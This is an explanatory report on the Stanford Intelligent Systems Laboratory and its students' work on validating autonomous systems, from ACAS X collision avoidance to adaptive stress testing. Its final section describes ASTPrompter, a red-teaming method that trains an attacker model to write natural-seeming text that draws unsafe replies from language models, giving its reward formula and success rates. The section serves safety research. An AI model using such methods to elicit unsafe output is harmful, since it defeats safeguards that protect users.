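# Mykel Kochenderfer's students and their influence on the verification and validation of autonomous systems

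## What is SISL, and what problem did its students take on?

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) is a research group in Stanford's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Its members write algorithms that make decisions under uncertainty, mainly for aircraft, cars and other systems whose mistakes can kill people. They also develop methods for checking whether such systems are safe. Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor, directs the lab.

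Kochenderfer studied computer science at Stanford and earned a doctorate in informatics from the University of Edinburgh in 2006, according to Stanford's faculty profile. Kochenderfer then worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The laboratory had worked on collision avoidance for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since the 1970s, and by 2011 Kochenderfer was technical lead on algorithms for the next generation of the system, according to a speaker's biography, the MIT Operations Research Center's *Mykel J. Kochenderfer* (2011). The early work there led to ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems. Kochenderfer joined Stanford's faculty in 2013, according to a witness biography, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Mykel Kochenderfer* (2015). On January 1, 2027, Kochenderfer will also become co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, according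 to an announcement from the center's parent institute, Stanford FSI's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026).

In *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Kochenderfer said that AI researchers had concentrated on building systems and had given relatively little attention to evaluating them rigorously before deployment. Kochenderfer worried that people would become "prematurely dependent on these systems before they're properly understood". This concern prompted *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook Kochenderfer wrote with Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss of the lab. Kochenderfer repeated the concern to Stanford FSI in November 2026 and added that countries need ways to coordinate when AI security incidents happen.

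Much of the lab's approach goes back to the Lincoln Laboratory years and the problem of what a computer should tell pilots to do when two aircraft are less than a minute from colliding. Sensors are noisy, and nobody knows exactly how either pilot will respond. The system has to alert early enough to be useful, but not so often that the crew stops trusting it. Failures are so rare that ordinary testing hardly ever produces one, but the designers still have to persuade a regulator that the system is safe.

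### From hand-written rules to a table of costs

Two mid-air collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, killed a total of 226 people and led the US to require an onboard system that works independently of air traffic control, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its logic is a large collection of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of that logic. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small enough, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming each time that the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that still gives the required separation, such as 400 feet.

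This works well when people behave as the rules assume. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and both crews follow its instructions.

Pilots do not always follow TCAS instructions. In July 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected the problem and reversed the second crew's instruction. Engineers later patched that case, but TCAS has many interacting rules, and each patch affects other cases in ways that are hard to predict.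 The other complaint was nuisance alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures that carried no collision risk.

ACAS X replaces the rules for choosing an instruction with a table of numbers. For each situation, the table lists the expected cost of every instruction the system could give, and of giving none, and the system chooses the option with the lowest. Engineers describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice, and a computer calculates the costs from it.

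An MDP has four parts. In the version of ACAS X that gives vertical instructions, the *state* consists of the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical rates, the previous instruction and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The *actions* are the instructions. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state, assuming that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that the pilot responds after a random delay. The *rewards*, here written as penalties, are very large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction.

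Dynamic programming then fills in the table backwards from the moment of possible collision, where the costs are obvious. One step earlier, the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · min C(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, T is the probability of reaching the next state s′, the sum is over all next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there. In an invented example, a collision has a cost of 1,000 and an alert has a cost of 10. If silence carries a 30% chance of collision at the next step and a climb instruction carries a 10% chance, silence has an expected cost of 300 and climbing has an expected cost of 10 + 100 = 110, so the system issues the climb instruction. If silence carries a 0.5% chance and climbing carries none, the expected costs are 5 and 10, so the system stays silent. The computer repeats this calculation for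 every state in that time step, then moves back another step and uses the results it just computed.

The actual problem needed as many as 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that in 2012 the optimization took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. SISL researchers later compressed such tables with neural networks because they were so large. Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and still some way off, the optimized logic waits to give an instruction, because random motion will soon put one aircraft above the other and an early instruction might point the wrong way.

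So far the calculation takes for granted that the system knows the state. In flight it has only noisy measurements, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). ACAS X handles this when it reads the table. Its tracking software produces a *belief*, a set of possible states with a probability attached to each, and the system averages the table's costs over them:

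C(b, a) = Σ b(s) · C(s, a)

If the belief assigns a 70% probability to a state where climbing has a penalty of 100 and 30% to one where the penalty is 400, the expected penalty for climbing is 190. This shortcut, known as QMDP, is fast enough to run every second. But the table's values are calculated as if the state were known, so they don't include the value of any information an action might bring.

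Engineers still did some tuning by hand. They chose the penalties and added others at the moment of lookup, for example to discourage descents near the ground. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X cut collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS, but it issued 38% *more* instructions on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced this increase to the optimization model, which did not explicitly include such approaches. A policy is optimal only for the model used to compute it, so someone has to test it against something other than that model.

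### Three questions to ask of a system

Engineers split that work into verification and validation. Verification means proving, under stated assumptions, that a system meets a written requirement. Validation means gathering evidence that it does its job acceptably in the conditions it will face. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that validation is often the only practical choice for large systems, because a proof has to cover every possible execution and becomes intractable as the system grows. A tester can instead treat the system as a black box, running it in simulation and observing what it does without analyzing its internal workings.

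The tester needs a safety property, ψ. For aircraft it might be that two of them never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, an event known as a near mid-air collision. The tester also needs a list of disturbances, meaning whatever the environment can vary, such as sensor noise or the other pilot's manoeuvres. Write x for one sequence of disturbances, p(x) for how likely that sequence is, and f(x) for what then happens. Corso and colleagues define three tasks:

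- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x that violate ψ, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the probability that f(x) violates ψ when x occurs as often as p(x) implies.

Falsification is the easiest task but can be the least informative. If the search can move the other aircraft without restriction, it may find a failure in which the other pilot chases the first aircraft, which designers don't need to fix. Looking for the most likely failure steers the search towards plausible events, and adaptive stress testing, one of the lab's best-known methods, was built for this task. Neither search estimates how often the system will fail, which is the number that matters to a regulator for certification.

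The obvious way to get that number is to simulate many random encounters and count the failures. Suppose each run fails with probability p. After N independent runs the fraction of failures has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). Divide by p, and for small p the relative error is close to

1 / √(Np)

For a relative error of 10%, Np has to be 100, so the tester has to see about a hundred failures. If p is one in a billion, that takes 10¹¹ runs. At a thousand simulated encounters a second, those runs would take more than three years, and any change to the logic would mean starting again. If the tester stopped at a billion runs, there would be a 37% chance of having seen no failures.

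Importance sampling is the standard remedy. The tester simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight in the final count to correct for the bias. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tried this on a self-driving system in simulated motorway traffic and needed 2 to 20 times less simulation than plain random sampling. The hard part is choosing which encounters to favour without knowing where the failures are. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer judged that existing versions still did not scale to systems that have many variables and make long sequences of decisions.

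### How regulators came to accept ACAS X

A failure probability also depends on p(x), the assumed frequency of each disturbance. If p(x) is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. For ACAS X, the frequencies came from encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft behave when they are close together. Lincoln Laboratory researchers built the newer models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One Bayesian network (a model of which variables depend on which) generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates how the aircraft move from each moment to the next. The team also replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts.

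The main safety measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2012 simulations it was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. The ratio suits this work because both probabilities are calculated from the same encounters, so an error in how common close encounters are tends to cancel out, though an error in how pilots behave during them does not. The team also tracked nuisance alerts, reversals and other things that pilots dislike, and spent 15 months alternating between simulating the system and adjusting it.

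The team then flew 279 scripted encounters in two major developmental flight tests of ACAS Xa, the member of the family meant to replace TCAS on large aircraft, according to Katz and colleagues. The flights showed whether the simulations matched real aircraft, and revealed pilots' complaints about the alerts and several performance problems. They were not meant to establish a tiny failure probability, which would take far more than 279 encounters. A nine-month operational evaluation during unscripted flying across the United States followed, and led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

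Acceptance finally came through published standards and an FAA order. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write aviation equipment standards by consensus among regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and controllers. The ACAS X standards include the logic itself as computer code. The FAA then issued an order telling manufacturers how to build compliant units. Operators did not have to switch to ACAS X. In 2025 the rules still required TCAS, and the two systems will be in use together for a long time. Katz and colleagues present the episode as a precedent for certifying more complex decision-making software. They are hardly neutral, since several of them worked on ACAS X, but anyone can check the published standards and the FAA's order.

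SISL did not run this large programme. Neal Suchy of the FAA led and funded it, and Wes Olson managed Lincoln Laboratory's part. Researchers had proposed alerting systems that used MDPs by 2004, before Kochenderfer arrived at Lincoln Laboratory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos wrote an early report to the FAA, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), with two MIT professors, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. The optimized table and the first encounter models already existed when Kochenderfer moved to Stanford in 2013. It was still an open question how to find the rare encounters in which a system like this fails, and how to prove anything about it once a neural network has replaced the table. Many of the lab's students went on to study these two problems.

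## Who trained at SISL, and where did they go?

The table below covers nine researchers who worked on these two problems or wrote related software and textbooks. Most trained at the lab as Stanford students. Ritchie Lee earned a doctorate elsewhere, and Robert Moss arrived with years of experience on ACAS X. Some of the evidence about their positions is several years old, so the last column gives its date.

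| Researcher | Training | Main contribution | Post or latest work, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie Lee | Carnegie Mellon, PhD 2019 | Adaptive stress testing | NASA Ames Research Center (2021) |
| Robert Moss | Stanford, MS 2021, then PhD | Validation of black-box systems | Chief executive, Valgo (2026) |
| Mark Koren | Stanford, PhD 2021 | Stress testing of self-driving cars | Stanford (2021) |
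| Anthony Corso | Stanford, PhD 2021 | Finding failures and estimating how likely they are | Chief technology officer, Terra AI (2024 or later) |
| Kyle Julian | Stanford | Neural networks for collision avoidance | Stanford (2019) |
| Sydney Katz | Stanford, PhD | Safety of machine-learned perception | Chief technology officer, Valgo (2026) |
| Zachary Sunberg | Stanford | Planning under uncertainty, POMDPs.jl | University of Colorado Boulder (2023) |
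| Maxim Egorov | Stanford, MS 2017 | POMDPs.jl | Principal software engineer, Mach Industries (since 2024) |
| Tim Wheeler | Stanford | Textbooks, POMDPs.jl | Textbook with Kochenderfer and Kyle Wray (2022) |

### Lee, Moss, Koren and Corso

Lee was modelling pilots before SISL existed. Lee's bibliography page on dblp, *Ritchie Lee*, lists a 2011 paper with David Wolpert that used game theory to describe how pilots behave in mid-air encounters. A year later Lee, Wolpert, Kochenderfer and two others published a paper on predicting how interacting people behave. Lee's 2019 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon covered adaptive stress testing and a way to sort the failures it finds into categories people can interpret. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) cites the dissertation without naming an adviser, so Kochenderfer is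 documented only as a co-author in the work.

By 2020 Lee had moved to NASA's Ames Research Center in California. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest account of the method. The paper has eight authors, from NASA, a Norwegian university, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Stanford, and Kochenderfer is the only one from Stanford. Adaptive stress testing was therefore a collaboration between institutions, rather than an invention of Stanford students that NASA later adopted. Lee also helped to train the students. Koren's doctoral thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), lists Lee as one of its advisers. In a master's thesis of the same year, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss thanked Lee for the "original development" of the approach and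 for guidance in extending it.

Moss is the clearest example of a student who brought expertise to the lab. Before coming to Stanford, Moss spent seven years at Lincoln Laboratory on the core team that designed and validated ACAS X. In the master's thesis, Moss thanks Kochenderfer, its principal adviser, for a decade of guidance, including their time together at Lincoln Laboratory. Moss then completed a Stanford doctorate in computer science on algorithms for validating safety-critical systems, and also worked at NASA Ames and at Xwing, an autonomous aircraft start-up that is now part of Joby Aviation.

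Koren and Corso both finished doctorates in aeronautics and astronautics under Kochenderfer in 2021. Koren adapted adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars and detailed simulators. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, covered how to sample failures efficiently and describe them in terms engineers can understand. The two also wrote the 2021 journal version of the lab's validation survey with Moss, Lee and Kochenderfer. The survey lists Koren's affiliation as Stanford and Lee's as NASA Ames.

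### Julian and Katz

Julian worked on replacing the large ACAS X tables with neural networks small enough for certified aircraft hardware. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) addresses the concern that a network might fail in encounters that simulation hasn't checked, since simulation can cover only a finite number. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied adaptive stress testing to neural networks that steer from images, so Julian contributed to both of the lab's main lines of safety research.

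Julian may have since joined Wing Aviation, the drone delivery company. Patent Leaderboard's *Kyle Julian* lists an inventor of that name in Mountain View, California, on three Wing patents issued in 2025, which concern when a drone should abort a delivery and when it should move the delivery point. The subject fits his work, but the listing does not link the inventor to Stanford. Even if he is the same person, the patents would not show that he works at Wing now, because patents often issue years after the work.

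Katz's doctorate, also in aeronautics and astronautics, was on safe machine learning. The thesis defence slides divide the work into probabilistic guarantees, verifying controllers that use images, designing perception systems around risk, and the safety requirements such systems should meet. The analysis is closed-loop, so it includes how a perception error affects what the aircraft does next. Katz has also worked at Reliable Robotics, Lincoln Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and NASA.

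### Sunberg, Egorov, Wheeler and POMDPs.jl

The other three are better known for work on making decisions than on testing them. Sunberg, who joined the faculty of the University of Colorado Boulder, studies planning when part of the state is hidden. A 2022 paper with Kochenderfer, *Improving automated driving through POMDP planning with human internal states*, treats other drivers' states of mind as part of that hidden state. Planners often represent their belief about the state by a limited number of sampled states, called particles. A 2023 paper with Kochenderfer and three others proves guarantees about how close to optimal the resulting plans are.

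Egorov left Stanford in 2017 with a master's degree in aeronautics and astronautics and computer science. Egorov then spent five years at Acubed, Airbus's Silicon Valley innovation center, the last two as head of simulation. After two years as director of applied science at a company called Actual, Egorov joined Mach Industries, a defence manufacturer, in 2024.

Egorov, Sunberg, Wheeler and others at the lab wrote POMDPs.jl, a software package in the Julia programming language. It lets a user describe a decision problem once and try different methods of solving it. The user specifies the states, actions, observations and rewards, and either gives the transition probabilities or supplies a simulator that generates transitions. A *solver* takes that description and returns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Other parts of the package update the belief as observations arrive and simulate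 the policy to see how well it does.

An invented example shows why it helps to be able to change solvers. A robot stands in front of two doors. Going through the safe one earns 10 points and going through the other costs 100, and the robot has no idea which is which. It can look, which costs 1 point and reveals the answer, or it can wait, which costs nothing and reveals nothing. QMDP, the shortcut ACAS X uses, values each action as if the robot will know the true state from the next step on. Ignoring any penalty for delay, it scores the actions like this:

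- Pick a door now: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45
- Look: −1 + 10 = 9
- Wait: 0 + 10 = 10

So the robot waits. It gains no information by waiting, so at the next step the scores are the same and it waits again, forever. A solver that plans over beliefs accounts for this and gives looking its correct value of 9, so the robot looks. POMDPs.jl lets the user compare the two solvers without rewriting the problem. QMDP's failure to value information matters less in collision avoidance, where the tracker receives new measurements whatever the system advises, than it does for a robot that must act to get them.

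The lab's testing methods are also available as software. Koren's thesis introduced the AST Toolbox, a free Python package with three ready-made search methods and templates for connecting a user's own simulator. Lee's package, AdaStress, is written in Julia, and JuliaHub's documentation lists its licence as the NASA Open Source Agreement. NASA's software engineering handbook catalogues AdaStress as a tool that Ames both owns and uses. That is good evidence that the software is used outside Stanford, though its author worked at Ames.

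### The textbooks and the validation course

Wheeler wrote two textbooks with Kochenderfer, *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019) and *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), both from MIT Press. Kyle Wray, who came to Stanford as a visiting scholar after a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, co-wrote the second. Together, the books teach the methods that much of the lab's research depends on, including the MDPs and POMDPs used to design ACAS X.

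*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, does the same for testing. Penguin Random House describes it as a book for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, with working code throughout. It starts with how to write down a validation problem, then covers falsification and estimating failure probabilities. Later chapters cover formal methods such as reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could reach and checks whether any of them is unsafe. The book also covers explaining failures and monitoring a system while it runs. It is broader than the lab's earlier survey, which dealt only with black-box testing. Students can use it to learn when a proof is feasible and when sampling is the only option.

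The book is already in use, but its publication date is unclear. A free PDF was available by July 2025, and an unofficial copy of Kochenderfer's homepage from April 2026 still listed the MIT Press edition as forthcoming.

Katz teaches the accompanying Stanford course, *Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, in the winter term. It is a companion to Kochenderfer's autumn course on decision making under uncertainty.

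In July 2025 a doctoral student from the lab taught some of the book's methods at JuliaCon, the annual conference for Julia programmers. The abstract, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), describes two aircraft on a collision course and a controller that observation errors can mislead. The session used this case to teach falsification, failure probability estimation and reachability analysis. The controller could be a neural network written in Python, so users would not have to move their own systems to Julia. The talk reached an audience outside Stanford, but it isn't evidence that anyone there went on to use the methods.

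### Valgo

Moss and Katz, who co-wrote the book, are now trying to sell this kind of analysis. They founded Valgo in 2025 with Jon Qian, an actuary with more than 12 years in insurance leadership. The start-up investor Y Combinator accepted the company into its Winter 2026 batch. According to Y Combinator's company profile, *Valgo*, insurers struggle to price cover for autonomous trucks and robots because these machines have almost no claims history. Valgo says it builds probabilistic models of routes, tasks and environments, runs simulations, and produces the loss estimate an insurer needs.

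This goes one step beyond a failure probability, because an insurer also needs to know what each failure costs. In outline:

expected loss = miles driven × Σ (failures of each type per mile × average cost of that type)

Suppose a fleet of trucks drives 10 million miles a year, and simulations predict one crash every 2 million miles at an average cost of $200,000. The insurer should expect five crashes and $1 million in claims. Now suppose half of those predicted crashes happen in heavy rain, and the real routes get twice as much heavy rain as the model assumed. The insurer should then expect about 7.5 crashes and $1.5 million in claims, so a premium based on the simulation would be far too low. The error again comes from a wrong p(x).

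Claims would eventually expose an error that large, but they help less when vehicles are very safe. Koren's thesis mentions that some experts have proposed that autonomous vehicles won't be safe enough until they crash only once every billion miles. At that rate, the same fleet would crash about once a century. An insurer could not correct its price from the fleet's claims, and would have to rely on the simulation or on data pooled from many fleets.

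The profile names no customers and gives no results. It also says that Moss and Katz "wrote the textbook" on validating safety-critical systems, though they are two of the book's four authors. Valgo is good evidence that two of the lab's graduates think there is a market for their methods, but there is no evidence yet that insurers agree. In October 2026, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's staff page, *Our People*, still listed both founders as postdoctoral scholars.

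### The Stanford Center for AI Safety and Terra AI

Corso stayed at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher and was executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety from 2021 to 2024. The center is part of the School of Engineering, and Kochenderfer has been a co-director since 2018. People often confuse it with the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit in San Francisco.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety brings together faculty from several departments. Its other co-directors are Clark Barrett, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, and Grace Gao, who works on navigation. The center's *Executive Overview* (2026), a document for prospective sponsors, lists five research areas: verification and validation, autonomous systems, the safety of foundation models such as large language models, human oversight, and governance.

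Companies can join the center for $50,000 to $300,000 a year. Members have included Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the consultancy Accenture. Other sponsors include DARPA, the National Science Foundation, Ford, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Members at the highest level can help faculty define research projects, so a company may have some say in research on the kind of product it sells. As a safeguard, the center promises to share all results of member-funded research with the public and to release any software as open source.

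Duncan Eddy, a postdoctoral researcher at SISL, appears to have been the next executive director. Stanford University's undated profile *Duncan Eddy* lists that as Eddy's current post. Eddy completed a Stanford doctorate in 2021 and had led satellite operations at Capella Space and Amazon's Project Kuiper. Kiana Jafari was executive director by February 2026 and still held the post in October.

Corso co-founded Terra AI and is its chief technology officer. The company develops decision-support tools for clean-energy projects and for finding critical minerals. Exploring for minerals is a natural POMDP, a larger version of the problem facing the robot in front of two doors. The state is the rock underground, which nobody can see. Drilling a hole is an expensive action that reveals a little of the rock, and the mining company eventually has to decide whether to mine or abandon the site.

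Corso had worked on such problems at Stanford. With Moss, Kochenderfer and Jef Caers, Corso developed BetaZero, a planning algorithm for POMDPs that need long sequences of decisions. It trains neural networks in advance to estimate how good a belief is and which actions look promising. When choosing an action, it searches through possible sequences of actions and observations, using the networks to avoid exploring most of them. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, BetaZero beat leading POMDP solvers on a variety of tasks, and the researchers also tested it on a real-world mineral exploration problem. In 2024, Corso also published work on choosing which data to collect from a geothermal reservoir. Whether or not Terra AI uses these algorithms, its business is close to the research Corso was already doing.

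## How does adaptive stress testing work, and where has it been used?

In adaptive stress testing (AST), a learning algorithm controls the disturbances around the system under test, such as another pilot's manoeuvres. The algorithm is rewarded for making the system fail through plausible disturbances. Lee, Kochenderfer and three co-authors presented the method in 2015 and tested it on aircraft collision avoidance. The 2020 paper by Lee and colleagues describes the method in full.

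### How the search works

Each simulated run is a loop. The algorithm picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the system under test responds. The simulator then reports how likely that disturbance was and whether the system has failed. If the run ends safely, it also reports the miss distance, a measure of how close the system came to failing. The algorithm collects these rewards:

- for each disturbance along the way, log p(x | s), the logarithm of its probability in the current state
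- if the run ends in a failure, a fixed reward, usually 0
- if the run ends without one, −d, where d is the miss distance

The sum of the logarithms of several probabilities is the logarithm of their product. So if the disturbances are independent from step to step, as Lee and colleagues assume, the total for a run that ends in failure is the log probability of the whole sequence plus a constant. The failure with the highest total is the most likely one.

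Suppose one failure needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1. Their product is 0.001, which has a natural logarithm of about −6.9. Another failure needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.01 and two with a probability of 0.9. Their product is 0.0081, which has a logarithm of about −4.8. AST ranks the second failure higher, even though it includes the least likely disturbance.

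The penalty for a safe run has to be large enough that failures score higher. A safe run of three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total log probability of about −0.3. If the aircraft miss each other by 500 metres and d is in metres, the run scores −500.3, which is lower than either failure. If d is in kilometres, the same run scores −0.8, which is higher than both failures, so the algorithm would learn to produce ordinary, safe flights.

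Several kinds of algorithm can choose the disturbances. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives Monte Carlo tree search and a policy-learning method as examples. Lee and colleagues used tree search, partly because the FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not observe. They had the algorithm choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing each disturbance directly. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the algorithm can return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

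From each such moment, the search usually picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

Here Q is the average score of runs that used the seed, N is the number of visits to that moment, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours seeds with few tries. There are so many possible seeds that the search could keep trying new ones without gathering much data on any of them, so another rule limits how quickly it adds new seeds.

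### Collision avoidance and flight management

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. They ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft, and the search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of those positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per position, it found one from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no near mid-air collisions.

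These percentages are not failure probabilities, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision and the search then looked for ways to cause one. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other and climbed towards it. Other failures happened only after a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the instruction, which pilots rarely do.

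The most useful case involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare encounters all three received conflicting messages and failed to separate vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, so the finding wasn't new, but it shows that AST can find a fault that matters to engineers.

A variant called differential AST runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best-scoring runs from each. Of those 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they swapped the two systems and searched again, 39 runs ended in a near collision only under TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to alert later, which reduces nuisance alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing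 or descending fast. An average over millions of encounters would show that ACAS X is safer overall, but it could easily hide this weakness.

Moss, Lee and engineers from GE then adapted the method to flight management software in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. They tested a developmental trajectory predictor, which turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The search varied the waypoints and winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles. A turn counted as a failure if its predicted length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its radius and angle.

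Each method got 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures found |
|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 |
| Cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling | 24 |
| Random simulation | 5 |
| Sampling real routes from a navigation database | 0 |

Many of the 4,394 failures AST found were close variations of one another, because once the search found a failure, it kept producing similar ones to raise the score. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, which the simulator could generate but rarely would. A more interesting failure came from two waypoints about 486 feet apart, which made the predicted turn run about three nautical miles too far. The team gave the failures to the developers, but it had tested the predictor in isolation, so nobody knew how such an error would affect an aircraft in flight.

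The reward also changed. Because the predictor needs a complete flight plan, the search received a reward only once the plan was complete. This reward combined likelihood with the size of the error, so the highest-scoring failure was a compromise between likelihood and severity.

### Self-driving cars

Koren applied AST to driving in 2018, with Lee, Kochenderfer and Saud Alsaif. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crosswalk. The disturbances included the pedestrians' movements and noise in the car's sensors, and a collision counted as a failure. They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. The neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator.

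Both methods work better with the miss distance. Without it, the algorithm can't tell whether it is getting closer to a failure and may just learn to choose likely disturbances. In 2020 Koren and Kochenderfer tried an algorithm called go-explore, which stores the situations it has reached and restarts from the promising ones. It found crosswalk collisions without using the miss distance, in cases where the other methods failed.

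Realistic simulators are slow to run. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), Koren and colleagues therefore first looked for a failure in a faster, less realistic simulator. That failure may not carry over exactly, since the two simulators can differ in their time steps or in how they model the car. To adapt it, the researchers used the backward algorithm, which starts the realistic simulation near the end of the known failure, where only a few more disturbances are needed, and learns to complete the collision. It then moves the starting point earlier and repeats. This took far fewer steps in the realistic simulator than running AST there from the beginning.

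The most likely collision may be one in which a pedestrian steps out so late that no car could stop, and the search may find that same collision repeatedly. In 2019 Corso, Kochenderfer and two co-authors changed the reward to favour varied collisions and those in which the car had behaved improperly. This made the results more useful to designers, but the search was no longer looking only for the most likely failure.

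Corso and Kochenderfer later searched for short logical descriptions of failures instead of single sequences of disturbances. An engineer can use such a description to see what a group of collisions has in common. To handle heavier traffic, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer split a scene into pairs, each consisting of the car under test and one other vehicle. They solved each pair separately, combined the answers, and tried this on a scene with five vehicles. This approximation can miss failures that depend on several drivers reacting to one another.

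### Estimating a failure probability from few runs

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), written with Kochenderfer and two co-authors from Xwing, Moss turned to estimating how often a system fails. The method fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts whether the system will fail on untested inputs and how uncertain each prediction is.

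The method places some new test points where the surrogate is most uncertain, some near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and some inside the predicted failure region, especially where inputs are likely. It refits the surrogate after each batch of runs. At the end, the tester estimates the failure probability by sampling the surrogate, which takes almost no compute, instead of the real system.

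The main application was a neural network that detects runways in images taken during an approach. On test problems, the method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives with orders of magnitude fewer runs. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, random simulation needs about a million runs to estimate its failure rate with a relative error of 10%, while a surrogate may need only enough runs to locate the edge of the failure region. A surrogate works best when a few variables describe the situation, such as the aircraft's distance and angle from the runway. It can miss a second, small failure region between the tested points, which would make the estimate too low.

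### Language models

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied AST to language models. All five researchers were at Stanford, and they included Eddy and Kochenderfer. The work is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Each part of AST has a counterpart:

- The disturbance is a piece of text written by an attacking model.
- Its probability is the probability that the model under test would have written that text itself.
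- A failure is unsafe text, as judged by a safety filter called Llama Guard 3.

Many automated attacks produce strange strings that a filter can catch and that ordinary users would never type. ASTPrompter looks for natural text that still leads to an unsafe continuation. Its reward is

α · U(reply) + ζ · U(attack and reply together) + γ · log p(attack) / length

U is the filter's unsafety score, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The second term covers pairs of texts that are harmless separately but not together. The third rewards low perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. An average log probability of −3 per token (a word or part of a word) gives a perplexity of e³, or about 20. An average of −5 gives about 148.

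Training started from harmless Reddit conversations. The attacker wrote two continuations, the model under test replied to each, and the attacker learned to prefer the continuation with the higher reward. This process repeated as the conversation branched.

Hardy and colleagues reported a success rate against Llama-3.1 8B about five times higher than that of earlier methods, with attacks that were 2.1 times as likely to occur. The attacks produced unsafe text in 22% to 75.8% of cases across four models, and attacks trained against one model also worked on others. When the researchers trained the attacker only to cause unsafe text, its attacks became less natural, so the reward had to include likelihood.

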